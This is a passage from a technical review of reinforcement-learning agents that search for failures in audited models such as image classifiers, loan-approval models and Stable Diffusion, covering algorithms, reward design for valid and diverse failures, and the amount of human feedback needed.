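The policy π gives the probability of action a in state s, and θ is its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns, and the gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction of change in θ that increases it fastest. The agent runs B episodes, where i is the episode number, t is the step within the episode, and Rᵢ is the episode's total reward. The agent then moves θ a small distance in the resulting gradient direction, which makes the actions in high-reward episodes more likely.

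Suppose the loan agent can either raise the income or change the loan's length in each state, and starts with a 50% chance of each. Each state has its own adjustable number that sets these odds. If the agent raises the income twice in one episode and receives a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 increases the probability of raising the income to about 62% in both states. The update credits the first rise after one episode, whereas Q-learning needed two.

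The drawback is that every edit in a successful episode gets credit, including useless ones. If the agent had also changed the applicant's phone number between the two rises, that edit would become more likely too. Averaging over many episodes removes most of this noise but takes more queries. Wang and colleagues also point out that a basic policy-gradient method has to discard its samples after each update, because they came from the old policy. Q-learning can reuse old samples, which is an advantage when the model's owner caps the number of queries.

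Actor-critic methods, such as the one Domico and colleagues use, combine the two approaches: an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. None of these algorithms learns much from episodes that earn no reward, so an agent rewarded only for complete failures of the audited model can spend most of its early queries learning little. Designers therefore often reward partial progress.

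### When the order of edits matters

A bandit problem is a simpler task in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, but its choices don't affect what it faces next. Wang and colleagues describe it as having a single unchanging state and a discount factor of zero. If one action builds the whole test input, the audit is a bandit problem, or an ordinary optimisation problem, even if its designers call it a Markov decision process.

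In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) define a Markov decision process in which the state is the original image and never changes. Each action is a complete noise pattern, and each episode lasts one step. They therefore remove the state from both the actor and the critic, which reduces the problem to a search for one good pattern. A small network learns to predict the reward, so the actor can train 120 times per query.

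Krone and colleagues can also send several patterns to the target model at once, because no pattern depends on the result of the one before. With batches of eight, the average number of rounds falls from 107 to 24, though the total number of queries rises. The method works well without choosing patterns in sequence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it needed a median of 50 queries to fool a classifier, compared with 67 for Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares to the image. Square Attack did slightly better on one model trained on ImageNet, with an average of 221 queries compared with 239.

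A contextual bandit falls between a plain bandit and a full sequential problem, because the best action depends on the input but the agent takes only one step. An agent faces a contextual bandit when it looks at a photograph, picks one of 125 combined alterations and then moves on to another photograph. It can learn that the model fails on dark photographs when they are tilted, but it has no future steps to plan for.

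Composing an input factor by factor often amounts to making a single decision in several steps. The agent makes nine choices before it queries the target model, and it learns nothing about the model between them. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that splitting one huge choice into a series of small ones can leave the best achievable values unchanged at the real decision points. The split makes the computation easier but does not make the audit sequential.

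In a test of a self-driving system, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. If another car brakes, for example, that changes where both cars will be a second later. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses Q-learning to build this kind of test case step by step. Fontes and Gay (2022) reviewed 124 publications on test generation, mostly for ordinary software, in *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation*. They found reinforcement learning effective where a test needs a sequence of inputs and a score is available.

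Even then, reinforcement learning may not help. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier driving study in which reinforcement learning had beaten random testing. With the same settings, but without a flaw in how the original study measured collisions, the advantage disappeared. A redesigned agent did beat random testing, so the result depends heavily on how the designers set up the problem.

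A typical classifier's output does not depend on earlier queries, so any sequence comes from the way the agent searches. In the loan example, the auditor could submit the applicant with an income of 50,000 straight away, and an agent with an action that raises income by 10,000 would need one step instead of two. Searching in steps is useful only if the intermediate outputs help the agent choose its next edit. If the first increase in income lowers the model's probability of approval from 0.80 to 0.65, the agent has a reason to continue, but it learns much less if the model returns only "approved".

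An auditor can therefore ask whether the best second edit depends on the model's output after the first. If it doesn't, a bandit method or random search will probably do as well as a sequential agent and be easier to run. If it does, a sequential agent may be worth training, but the auditor still needs to compare it with random search given the same number of queries.

### Reusing what earlier queries taught

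Even when each input needs only one edit, another reason to train an agent is that it might amortise the search across inputs. In *AutoAttacker*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen argue that the usual black-box methods waste limited queries by searching each input from scratch, without using what they learned from earlier ones. A policy that takes the input as part of its state can use the results from one image to choose edits for the next.

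Their experiment gives this argument little support. The agent altered handwritten digits, taking at most 100 steps per image, to make a classifier mistake each digit for the next one up, such as a 1 for a 2. When it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, it succeeded on 6% of images, with an average of 19 queries per success. GenAttack, a method that searches each image separately, succeeded on every image with an average of 996 queries.

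The figure of 19 leaves out the failed attempts. If each failed attempt used all 100 steps, the agent made about 1,600 queries per success, which is more than GenAttack. With a looser limit of 0.4, it succeeded on 44% of images and made about 140 queries per success by the same calculation, but there is no GenAttack result at that limit for comparison. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call their results preliminary. They did not test an agent that started from scratch on each image, so the experiment cannot show how much the carried-over knowledge helped.

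Domico and colleagues provide better evidence. During training, their agents' success rate rose by up to 13.2% and the number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. The agents also did about as well on new images. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate was 64% on both the 5,000 training images and 5,000 unseen ones, with an average of 265 queries on the training images and 259 on the unseen ones. The agent had therefore learned ways to fool that classifier that also worked on images outside its training set.

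The advantage over searching each image separately is less consistent. On the same unseen images, Square Attack succeeded 61% of the time with an average of 350 queries. On another classifier, which reads house numbers, Square Attack succeeded more often than the comparable agent (48% against 45%) and used fewer queries. Domico and colleagues' best result is 17% more success with 31% fewer queries, but that agent also changed the images more than Square Attack did. On the same model, their agent with an equal limit on distortion succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 48% for Square Attack, and used only about 7% fewer queries.

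These comparisons also leave out the queries used in training. Ma and Feng give a formula for the number of inputs, N, at which training starts to pay off:

N = C / [c × (Q₀ − Q₁)]

C is the cost of training, and c is the cost of a query. Q₀ and Q₁ are the average numbers of queries per input without and with a trained agent. Suppose training takes 500,000 queries. If the agent then saves 91 queries per input, as in the comparison of 350 with 259, it makes up for the training queries after about 5,500 inputs. If it saves only 18, it needs nearly 28,000 inputs. Ma and Feng describe C as computing cost, but their agent also queries the target model throughout training. Those queries may matter more than computing to an auditor with a cap on queries.

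Amortised search fails if the target model's failures share no pattern. If one applicant is refused because of an odd mix of age and debt, and another because of an unrelated mix of job and postcode, learning about the first won't help with the second. The auditor then has to search each input separately, even after training an agent. Krone and colleagues train a new agent for every image and still need few queries. They allow almost six times as much total change to an image as Domico and colleagues do, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but their work shows that a search can be efficient without reusing what was learned from other images.

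A strong shared pattern lets an agent save queries by reusing what worked before, but this also makes the agent more likely to repeat itself. The repeated tests can still help the auditor map how far a failure region extends.

The other problem is that the target model may change. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume that it stays the same between queries, but a lender who learns of a failure will probably retrain the model. Suppose that in the loan example the lender fixes the income failure after the second episode, when the first and second rises have values of 0.225 and 0.75. The agent makes the same edits again and gets no reward. The value of the second rise falls to 0.375, but the value of the first doubles to 0.45, because the agent updates it using the old value of the second. The agent now favors the first rise more strongly, even though it no longer leads to a failure, and needs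 further queries to correct its value.

Retraining the audited model may leave many other failures in place, so an old policy could still be a useful starting point. Domico and colleagues suggest adapting a trained agent to a new target model. They expect this to work better than training a new agent from scratch, but they have not tested it.

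## Reward signals for valid, informative failures

An audit agent learns to produce whatever maximizes its reward. If it is rewarded for any wrong output from the audited model, it may fill the auditor's list with black images, impossible loan applicants and many copies of one mistake. Designers can add terms to the reward to prevent this, but each term has a drawback, and some create new problems.

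### What makes a failure worth finding

An altered input is useful only if someone can still say what it shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. By this definition, a photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal. A digitally altered image of a dog is valid if the expert can still recognise the dog, even if the image looks unreal. For an audit, a valid test case must also be an input that could occur in use.

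Label preservation means that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. If an agent bends a handwritten 5 until it easily reads as a 6 but keeps the old label, it collects a reward when the classifier correctly answers "6". Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge images from five test generators. In photographs of house numbers, on average only 38% of the recognisable images still showed the original digit. In ordinary photographs, the original label remained correct at least 83% of the time for every generator tested.

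A reward that only counts wrong outputs can therefore favour the worse method. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic search, which mutates and recombines candidate images and keeps the most promising. With small initial mutations, one generator produced 66 house-number images that fooled the classifier, and human judges confirmed that 15 were readable and kept their label. With mutations ten times larger, 95 images fooled the classifier but only 4 passed the same check. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, however, the larger mutations produced more confirmed failures (37 compared with 29), so the best mutation size depends on the data.

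To be informative, a test case must also reveal a new failure. Diversity is a property of the whole set of test cases, and the auditor wants diverse failures more than diverse inputs. A thousand photographs of different cats may all reveal the same failure if the classifier gets them wrong because they are too dim.

### Paying only for wrong outputs

The simplest reward pays for misclassification:

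r = 1 if f(x′) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

Here f is the target model, x′ is the altered input and y is its correct label. This reward matches what the auditor wants to find, provided that y is still correct, but it is sparse, meaning that most actions receive no reward. If one random alteration in 1,000 causes a failure, the agent will need 1,000 attempts on average to receive its first reward. Until then, the reward gives no basis for choosing one action over another. A photograph that the model classifies as "cat" with 51% confidence receives zero, as does one classified with 99% confidence, although the first is much closer to causing a failure.

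The agent can also earn this reward without altering the image. AlexNet, an older image classifier that Sagar and colleagues audited, labels about 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so an agent that left every photograph unaltered would be rewarded for more than 40% of them. Maryam and colleagues avoid this by discarding any starting image that the classifier already mislabels. The auditor should record those errors separately, because they are real failures that the agent didn't have to search for.

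### Paying for progress towards a failure

If the target model returns probabilities, the reward can give the agent credit for getting closer to a failure. One measure of closeness is the model's loss on the correct label:

L = −ln p(y)

The loss rises as the model's probability for the correct label, p(y), falls. An edit that cuts the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.40 raises the loss by 0.69, so the agent can learn from it even though the output may still be "cat". Domico and colleagues trained an agent whose reward is this increase in loss.

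The loss ignores how the model spreads the rest of its confidence. Suppose the model gives "cat" 0.45 and "fox" 0.44 for one photograph. For another, it gives "cat" 0.45 and no other label more than 0.05. The loss is 0.80 for both, but only the first photograph is close to failing. The genetic search by Maryam and colleagues uses the margin instead:

m = p(y) − the highest probability of any other label

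The margin m is 0.01 for the first photograph and at least 0.40 for the second. It drops below zero when the model's output becomes wrong. A reinforcement-learning agent could use −m as its reward.

Rewards for progress can also lead an agent to repeat the same edits. Suppose that raising an applicant's income lowers the model's probability of approval from 0.80 to 0.65, and that undoing the change restores it. If the agent earns a reward of 0.15 for each fall and loses nothing for each rise, it can alternate between the two edits until the episode ends without producing a refusal.

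A standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, apply to an agent that looks for weaknesses in robot arms. It adds this bonus to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a score for how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. In the loan example, Φ could be the probability of refusal. With γ = 1, the first edit earns a bonus of 0.15 and undoing it earns −0.15, so the agent gains no bonus overall by making an edit and then undoing it. If the designer also sets Φ to zero at the end of the episode, the discounted bonuses always add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that total, so the bonus guides its learning without changing which policy is best. However, someone has to choose Φ, and a poor choice can slow learning.

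Rewards that grow with the model's confidence also favour high-confidence errors. This suits a hospital that sends only uncertain scans to a radiologist, because nobody checks the confident errors. It suits a lending audit less well, because a wrongful refusal harms an applicant as much at 51% confidence as at 99%.

### A reward that can punish uncertain errors

The image reward that Sagar and colleagues use shows how a sensible-looking formula can go wrong:

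R = K × ln[score / (1 − score + const)] if the label is wrong, and −1 otherwise

The score is the probability of the model's top label, K is a scaling factor, and const is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring const, the formula gives these rewards:

| Target model's output | Reward | With K = 1 | With K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, score 0.999 | 6.91K | 6.91 | 34.53 |
| Wrong, score 0.9 | 2.20K | 2.20 | 10.99 |
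| Wrong, score 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, score 0.3 | −0.85K | −0.85 | −4.24 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |

One error with a score of 0.999 earns more than three errors with a score of 0.9 combined. An error earns less than a correct answer if its score is below 1/(1 + e^(1/K)), which is 0.27 for K = 1 and 0.45 for K = 5. For example, an error with a score of 0.3 earns less than a correct answer when K is above about 1.18. The agent therefore learns to avoid alterations that leave the model both wrong and unsure.

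This can hide the edge of a failure region from an agent that alters images in small steps. Where the output switches between two labels, their probabilities are equal, so neither can be above 0.5. Suppose the model gives "cat" 0.42 and "fox" 0.41, and darkening the image slightly more swaps the two figures. The output is now wrong, but with K = 5 the reward falls from −1 to −1.61. The agent has to continue past this drop before its reward improves.

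The paper doesn't give a value for K, but the step penalty suggests that it is above 1.18. In a fine-grained search mode, where the agent makes small changes one after another, the reward becomes:

R(fine) = R − α × steps

Here, steps is the number of actions the agent needs to reach a failure. Sagar and colleagues found that α = 5 worked best. If K were 1.18, an error on the first step would need a score of nearly 0.99 to earn a positive reward. They report that the agent took more steps when the penalty exceeded the reward for failure, so they would have had reason to avoid this.

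The problem can't arise with only two labels, as in a loan decision, because the top label always has a probability of at least 0.5. For models with more labels, a simple fix is to reward errors with −K × ln(1 − score), again adding a small constant to prevent infinite values. This reward still grows with confidence, but it is positive for every error. With K = 1, an error with a score of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.36, and one with a score of 0.9 gets 2.30.

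### What a step should cost

A cost for each step or query discourages the agent from using up the auditor's budget on one stubborn input. The discount factor also favours quick failures, but an explicit cost is easier to relate to a budget:

R = r − c × n

Here r is the reward for a failure, n is the number of queries the agent used to find it, and c is the penalty per query. If r is 1 and the auditor will allow up to 200 queries per failure, c should be 1/200, or 0.005.

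If the penalty per step is too high, it discourages the agent from pursuing failures that need a sequential search. With K = 10 and α = 5, an error with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 1.97 if the agent reaches it in four steps, but −3.03 if it takes five. In a separate experiment on text summaries, Sagar and colleagues subtract a full point per step from a quality term that can't exceed 1. Saving one step therefore changes the reward by as much as the difference between a perfect summary and a useless one, so the agent has little reason to look for worse failures if they take longer to reach.

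### Paying for a broken rule

An agent can also earn its reward by making the target model break a metamorphic relation, which needs no label. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, define such a relation formally as a set of allowed combinations of inputs and outputs. For one original input x and one altered input x′, the reward is:

r = 1 if the combination (x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) is not in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise

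Spieker and Gotlieb's agent is a contextual bandit. The software draws a stored test and describes it to the bandit as a list of numbers. The bandit picks a relation, and a second bandit picks the relation's settings, such as the size of the change. The software then runs the altered test and reports whether the relation held. Over time, the bandit learns which relations are likely to reveal faults on which kinds of input. In early experiments, they found this more efficient than general reinforcement-learning agents limited to one step.

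This reward is also sparse, but some relations allow a graded version. For the rule that a higher income must not hurt an applicant, the reward can be:

r = max(0, p(x) − p(x′))

Here p is the model's probability of approval, and x′ has a higher income than x but is otherwise identical. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the agent earns a reward of 0.15, even though the model still approves the loan.

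Under such a reward, the agent gets nothing for testing some faulty models, because they satisfy the relation being tested. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives this relation for a program that computes factorials: if the output for n is r, the output for n + 1 should be r × (n + 1). A broken program that always returns zero satisfies this relation, just as a classifier that always answers "dog" passes a rotation test.

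The reward can also credit an edit that corrects a model's error instead of causing one. If the model labels an upright cat as a fox and then labels the rotated copy correctly, the outputs disagree and the agent gets its reward. Starting only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, as checked against trusted labels, prevents this, but those labels take human time to produce.

### Darkening an image until nobody can label it

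Suppose an agent can keep darkening a photograph and earns a reward whenever the target model's output differs from the original label. Once the photographs are completely black, they are identical, so the model gives them all the same label. With 1,000 equally common labels, that answer counts as wrong for 999 of every 1,000 photographs. The agent therefore earns the reward almost every time, although the auditor learns nothing from these failures.

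Sagar and colleagues' fine-grained agent mostly chose heavy darkening, with little rotation or change in saturation. They conclude that darkness contributes most to the model's errors. This may be correct, but their image reward has no term for whether a person can still recognise the object. The agent's preference alone doesn't show whether the classifier handles dim photographs badly or the photographs were too dark for anyone to recognise the object.

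One remedy is to limit alterations to a range that people can tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure how much a transformation degrades an image with this formula:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an automatic measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. Hu and colleagues set Δ to zero if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. They limit Δ instead of the brightness setting because the same increase in brightness can make an object clearer in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one.

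Experiments with people then measured how large Δ can be before human performance suffers. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 for recognising objects correctly and 0.91 for giving the same answer as before the frost was added. An audit agent could lose its reward whenever Δ exceeds the relevant limit.

Setting these limits takes a lot of human effort. Hu and colleagues needed about 2,000 participants to cover eight transformations, all for recognising cars. An auditor of chest X-rays would need new experiments with radiologists. The limits also describe average human performance, so an individual image within them may still be unreadable. An alternative that takes less effort is to favour small changes, and Spieker and Gotlieb also use their method to look for the smallest change that reveals a fault. However, favouring small changes makes the agent less likely to find failures that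 occur only under large but realistic changes, such as from day to night.

Another remedy is a learned validator, a program that estimates whether an input belongs to the model's domain. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators built on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar kinds of image more accurately, so a large error suggests an invalid input. The reward could then be:

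R = r − λ if the rebuilding error is above a threshold, and r otherwise

The penalty λ must be larger than the biggest reward for a failure, or the agent can still profit from invalid inputs.

Validators run without human help, but they agreed with people only 78% of the time in Riccio and Tonella's study. They rejected nearly all the house numbers that one generator redrew in black and white, though people could read 61% of them. They also accepted every ImageNet-style picture from another generator, though people recognised only 60%. An agent trained against such a validator may learn to produce invalid images that the validator accepts. The validators also don't check whether the label has changed, so a 5 that has become a perfect 6 would pass.

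A third option is to test each input on several models. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to sequential controllers, which are programs that make a series of decisions, such as game-playing programs. Their difficulty score is the share of controllers that fail a test, except that a test they all fail scores zero because it may be impossible. With five controllers, a test that four fail scores 0.8.

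The same rule would give no reward for a black photograph if all five classifiers mislabelled it. But it would also give no reward for real failures that all five share, and these may be the most important ones if every available model learned from similar data. Each test also takes five runs instead of one.

The penalty for invalid inputs has to work correctly with the rest of the reward formula, however the designer detects those inputs. In an image-generation experiment, Sagar and colleagues had people score pictures for bias and quality, and multiplied the two scores to get the reward. An invalid picture could receive a score of −1, but if it received −1 for both bias and quality, the product would be +1 and the agent would earn a small reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty after the multiplication would avoid this.

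### Inventing a 20-year-old with 25 years of work

An agent that edits loan applications can find failures by creating people who can't exist. If the model has never seen an applicant aged 20 with 25 years of work experience, its output may be erratic, and the agent can earn rewards by producing more such applicants. Limiting the size of each edit won't prevent this. A single edit to age can make an applicant aged 45 with 25 years of work experience impossible, and a change of only a few years can make one aged 42 with the same experience doubtful.

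Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that altered records should be coherent, meaning that their columns remain consistent with one another. For example, body mass index depends on height and weight, so it must change if either does. Some columns, such as date of birth, shouldn't change.

A penalty for incoherence could compare years of work with the years since the applicant turned 16:

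penalty = λ × max(0, years of work − (age − 16))

The 20-year-old's years of work exceed the limit by 21. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.21, and an agent that receives a reward of 1 for a failure still gains 0.79 by generating this applicant. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 2.1, so the agent ends up with a negative reward. Even then, an applicant who exceeds the limit by five years incurs a penalty of only 0.5, so the agent still gains 0.5. Blocking impossible edits is therefore safer than penalizing them.

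Where one column follows exactly from others, the software can recalculate it after each edit. For looser connections, Itzhakev and colleagues train regression models, which predict a column's likely value from the columns that influence it. This works only if the dependencies don't run in a circle. The models also pull records towards typical values, so the agent may miss unusual but real people. Hand-written rules can exclude such people too. For example, the limit above would exclude somebody who started work on a family farm at 14.

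Itzhakev and colleagues also propose comparing an altered record with normal records from the class that the target model predicts for it. This helps them judge how easily a defender could spot an attack, but it would make a poor penalty for an audit. If the model wrongly refuses a strong applicant, that applicant will look out of place among the people it normally refuses, so the penalty would fall on the failures the auditor is looking for. Comparing the record with the class it should belong to avoids this problem but requires a correct label.

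### Repeating one failure a thousand times

Under a flat reward, a thousand copies of one failure earn 1,000, while a search for a different failure may earn nothing. Sagar and colleagues' image reward has no diversity term, and their agent's choices were less varied than random search's. On AlexNet, the entropy of the choices, which measures how evenly they are spread, was 5.69 for the agent and 6.92 for random search. If the unit is bits, these values are equivalent to even spreads over about 52 and 121 of the 125 alterations, respectively. Sagar and colleagues interpret the agent's lower entropy as a sign that it is more certain about its discoveries, but an auditor who wants many kinds of failure may prefer a wider spread.

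A simple remedy is to pay less for each repeat:

r = 1/n for the nth failure of the same kind

If the nth failure of a kind earns a reward of 1/n, the thousandth copy earns 0.001, and all thousand together earn about 7.5, less than eight new kinds of failure would. It is difficult to decide which failures are of the same kind. If the groups are too broad, the agent stops looking after finding one of several distinct problems, and if they are too narrow, it can collect full rewards for near-copies.

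In *RoboMD*, Sagar and colleagues use a penalty that doesn't need groups. The reward for a failure is:

R = K(failure) / (d + 1) − 5N

Here K(failure) is the base reward, d is a penalty that grows with distance from known examples, and N is the number of times in a row the agent has repeated the same action. If the base reward were 100, a failure at a known example would receive 100, a failure with a distance penalty of 1 would receive 50, and 20 consecutive repeats would cancel a reward of 100. The distance penalty keeps the agent near cases where its predictions are reliable, which limits how far it can explore. N counts only consecutive repeats, so an agent can avoid the repeat penalty by alternating between two known failures.

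A curiosity bonus measures novelty without groups or counts. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, calculate it from two small neural networks:

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

T is a network with fixed random settings, and P is a network that learns to copy T's output on the states it has seen. The bonus, E(s), is the squared difference between their outputs. Suppose T's output for a new state is (0.2, 0.8) and P's is (0.6, 0.5). The bonus is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After P has trained on many similar states, its output might be (0.25, 0.75). The bonus then falls to 0.005, which gives the agent more reason to explore different states.

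The bonus measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how useful it is. An image of random noise is unfamiliar, so an agent that receives the bonus for any input may produce noise. A new background can also make an image unfamiliar even when the same failure has already been found. For a classifier, it may work better to base the bonus on the type of alteration and the wrong label rather than on the whole image, and to give it only for valid failures. However, the agent would then receive no bonus for exploring before its first valid failure, when it most needs guidance.

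Novelty rewards also shrink as the search goes on, so the same edit to the same input earns less later. The reward therefore depends on the failures the agent has already found, but the agent's state usually doesn't include them, so its learned values become out of date. The designer can add a record of these failures to the state, which makes learning harder, or let the agent keep adjusting to the changing reward.

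### Evidence that rewarding diversity works

The best evidence for diversity rewards comes from tests of sequential controllers, not classifiers. CureFuzz, a program by He and colleagues, tests controllers for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. It keeps a collection of starting scenarios and alters those that seem new or likely to cause a crash. It found more crashes, and more distinct types of crash, than the best earlier method. After the researchers used these crashes to repair the controllers, CureFuzz found 73% fewer faults. However, CureFuzz isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, and it uses a curiosity bonus to choose which scenarios to alter.

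Betten and colleagues promote diversity with an archive instead of a bonus. They describe each test by two measurements of how the controllers behave on it, and divide the possible values into a grid. They keep only the most difficult test in each cell, so similar failures don't fill the archive. In four simulated environments, tests chosen by several controllers exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen by one, and the archive could make the collection more varied. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues had already used related methods to find varied faults in such controllers in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

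The *RoboMD* agent found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses in robot arms than vision-language models did. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the repeat penalty contributed.

These results may not carry over fully to classifiers. A controller passes through many states in each run, and CureFuzz averages its curiosity bonus over all of them, so it can detect that a familiar-looking start led to new behaviour. A classifier gives only one output for each input, which reveals much less about whether two failures differ. An archive is probably easier to adapt, because its cells could be combinations of the correct label, the wrong label and the type of alteration. But 1,000 labels would produce nearly a million pairs of correct and wrong labels alone, so the designer would have to merge similar ones.

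### Combining the terms

Adding the terms together lets an agent make up for a bad score on one with a good score on another. For example, a very confident error can outweigh a penalty for an impossible applicant. Multiplying the essential terms prevents this:

R = V × F × (1/n) − c

V is 1 if the input passes the validity checks and 0 if it doesn't. F is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. n is the number of failures of the same kind so far, including this one, and c is the cost of a query. The following table compares this formula at c = 0.005 with the confidence-based image reward at K = 5.

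| Result of a query | Confidence-based reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of failure, score 0.9 | 10.99 | 0.995 |
| New kind of failure, score 0.3 | −4.24 | 0.995 |
| Thousandth failure of one kind, score 0.9 | 10.99 | −0.004 |
| Black image with a "wrong" label, score 0.9 | 10.99 | −0.005 |
| Correct output | −1 | −0.005 |

Under the combined reward, after 200 failures of the same kind, another one no longer earns enough to offset the query penalty. An auditor who wants to map a failure region in detail can lower that penalty or make the reward for repeats shrink more slowly.

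The combined reward is sparse again, so the agent still needs help early in training. Potential-based shaping can help by using the margin to indicate how close each input is to failing. But shaping will also lead the agent towards invalid inputs if they have low margins, and it will waste queries on them before learning that they earn no reward. Blocking invalid edits before the query avoids this waste, but only for problems that the designer has anticipated.

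## How much human feedback the agent needs

"Minimal human feedback" is vague unless an auditor says how many judgements people give and when. In one experiment by Sagar and colleagues, people gave 1,000 scores while the agent was learning and one to four preferences after it had finished. Someone summarizing the experiment could truthfully quote either number.

### Four places for a person

People can decide which edits to allow before training starts. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, Condor and Pardos (2024) let an agent add phrases to students' answers from a set of 20 chosen in advance. People make this choice only once, however many inputs the agent later generates. Limiting the edits can exclude impossible inputs, but it also prevents the agent from finding failures that require other edits. Sagar and colleagues consider the edits easy to choose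 when testing a program that detects parked aircraft in aerial images, because darkness and viewing angle are obvious candidates. The choice is harder when testing for social bias, because someone must first suspect that a attribute such as a person's profession affects the model's output.

People can also score outputs during training, which can steer the agent away from worthless inputs, such as black images, while it is still learning. However, if people supply all the rewards, longer training requires more scores.

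Labeling only uncertain cases takes less human feedback. *Beat the Machine* points out that most strategies for choosing what to label pick the cases where the model is least certain. In an audit, this misses confident errors, such as a cat that the target model labels "fox" with 99% confidence. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) instead looks for predictions that change more easily than others made with similar confidence. If most predictions with 99% confidence survive large alterations to the input but one flips after a tiny alteration, a person should check that one.

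People can also give feedback at the end, by judging the failures the agent has found. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service chatbots automatically, and an expert then reviewed 33 suspected failures. Such a review can remove false alarms and trivial failures, but it can't find failures the agent missed.

| When people judge | Number of judgements | Errors they can catch | Errors they miss |
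|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, choosing edits | 20 phrases (Condor and Pardos) | Impossible or meaningless inputs | Failures that need other edits |
| During training, scoring outputs | 1,000 scores (Sagar and colleagues) | Rewards for worthless outputs | Problems visible only across many outputs |
| Whenever a case is uncertain | Set by the auditor's budget | Doubtful labels and borderline inputs | Confident errors |
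| After the search, judging failures | 1 to 4 preferences (Sagar and colleagues), 33 reviews (Lin and colleagues) | False alarms and trivial failures | Failures the agent never found |

The length of a final review depends on how many of the suspected failures are valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people reviewed handwritten digits that a generator had altered to change a classifier's answer. They judged 11 of 25 valid, so an auditor would review about 2.3 images for each usable failure. Keeping the generator closer to typical digits raised the valid share to 80%, or 1.25 images per usable failure, but it may also exclude unusual but real digits.

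When the agent receives few human judgements, each mistaken one matters more. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) notes that people make more errors as they tire. Maryam and colleagues had several people assess each image independently, which makes the verdicts more reliable but multiplies the work. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) describes software that finds the labels that conflict most with the others, so people need to recheck only those.

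### 1,000 scores for 27 combinations of words

The experiment by Sagar and colleagues audits Stable Diffusion v1-4, a model that draws pictures from written prompts. It isn't a classifier, and no stored label shows whether a picture is biased or badly drawn, so people had to act as the test oracle. The state is one of 21 prompt templates, for example one about a person brainstorming new ideas. The agent fills in three blanks:

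- an attribute (unique, distinctive or cool)
- a profession (scientist, artist or professor)
- a place (corporate office, research center or classroom)

This gives 27 combinations of words and 567 possible prompts. People rated the pictures for quality and for bias in gender, skin tone, race and similar respects. The reward for an episode is:

R = (1/N) × Σ (bias × quality)

N, the number of ratings in an episode, averages 10 because people gave 1,000 ratings over 100 episodes. An appendix describes a survey in which 50 participants rated pictures on these two measures. If they supplied all 1,000 ratings, each gave about 20, which would take a few minutes.

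Collecting 1,000 ratings takes little effort per person, but 1,000 is a lot for a search of only 27 word combinations. An auditor could do without the agent by spreading the ratings evenly, about 37 per combination, and ranking the averages. The agent may still use the ratings better by concentrating on the worst combinations. In a comparison of search methods, it found 85 failures in Stable Diffusion, while random search found 31 and no other method found more than 28. But with only 27 combinations, many of those 85 failures must repeat a combination. An agent would save more human effort in a search with thousands of combinations, where people couldn't rate them all.

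The formula may also reward the wrong pictures. Sagar and colleagues want the agent to find combinations that produce the most bias and the worst quality, and both ratings go up to 10. If a quality rating of 10 means a good picture, a picture with a bias of 8 and a quality of 9 earns 72, while an equally biased picture with a quality of 2 earns 16. The agent would then learn to avoid low-quality pictures instead of finding them.

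A single picture is also a poor basis for judging bias. One picture of a male scientist doesn't show bias, because the bias lies in drawing most scientists as men. Raters who see a series of pictures may notice the pattern, but they have to express it as a score for one picture.

### An automatic score in place of the raters

Sagar and colleagues also trained the agent without human ratings, using a model called CLIP. It turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers, and a text and a picture that match get similar lists. The reward is:

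R = 100 × (1 − similarity)

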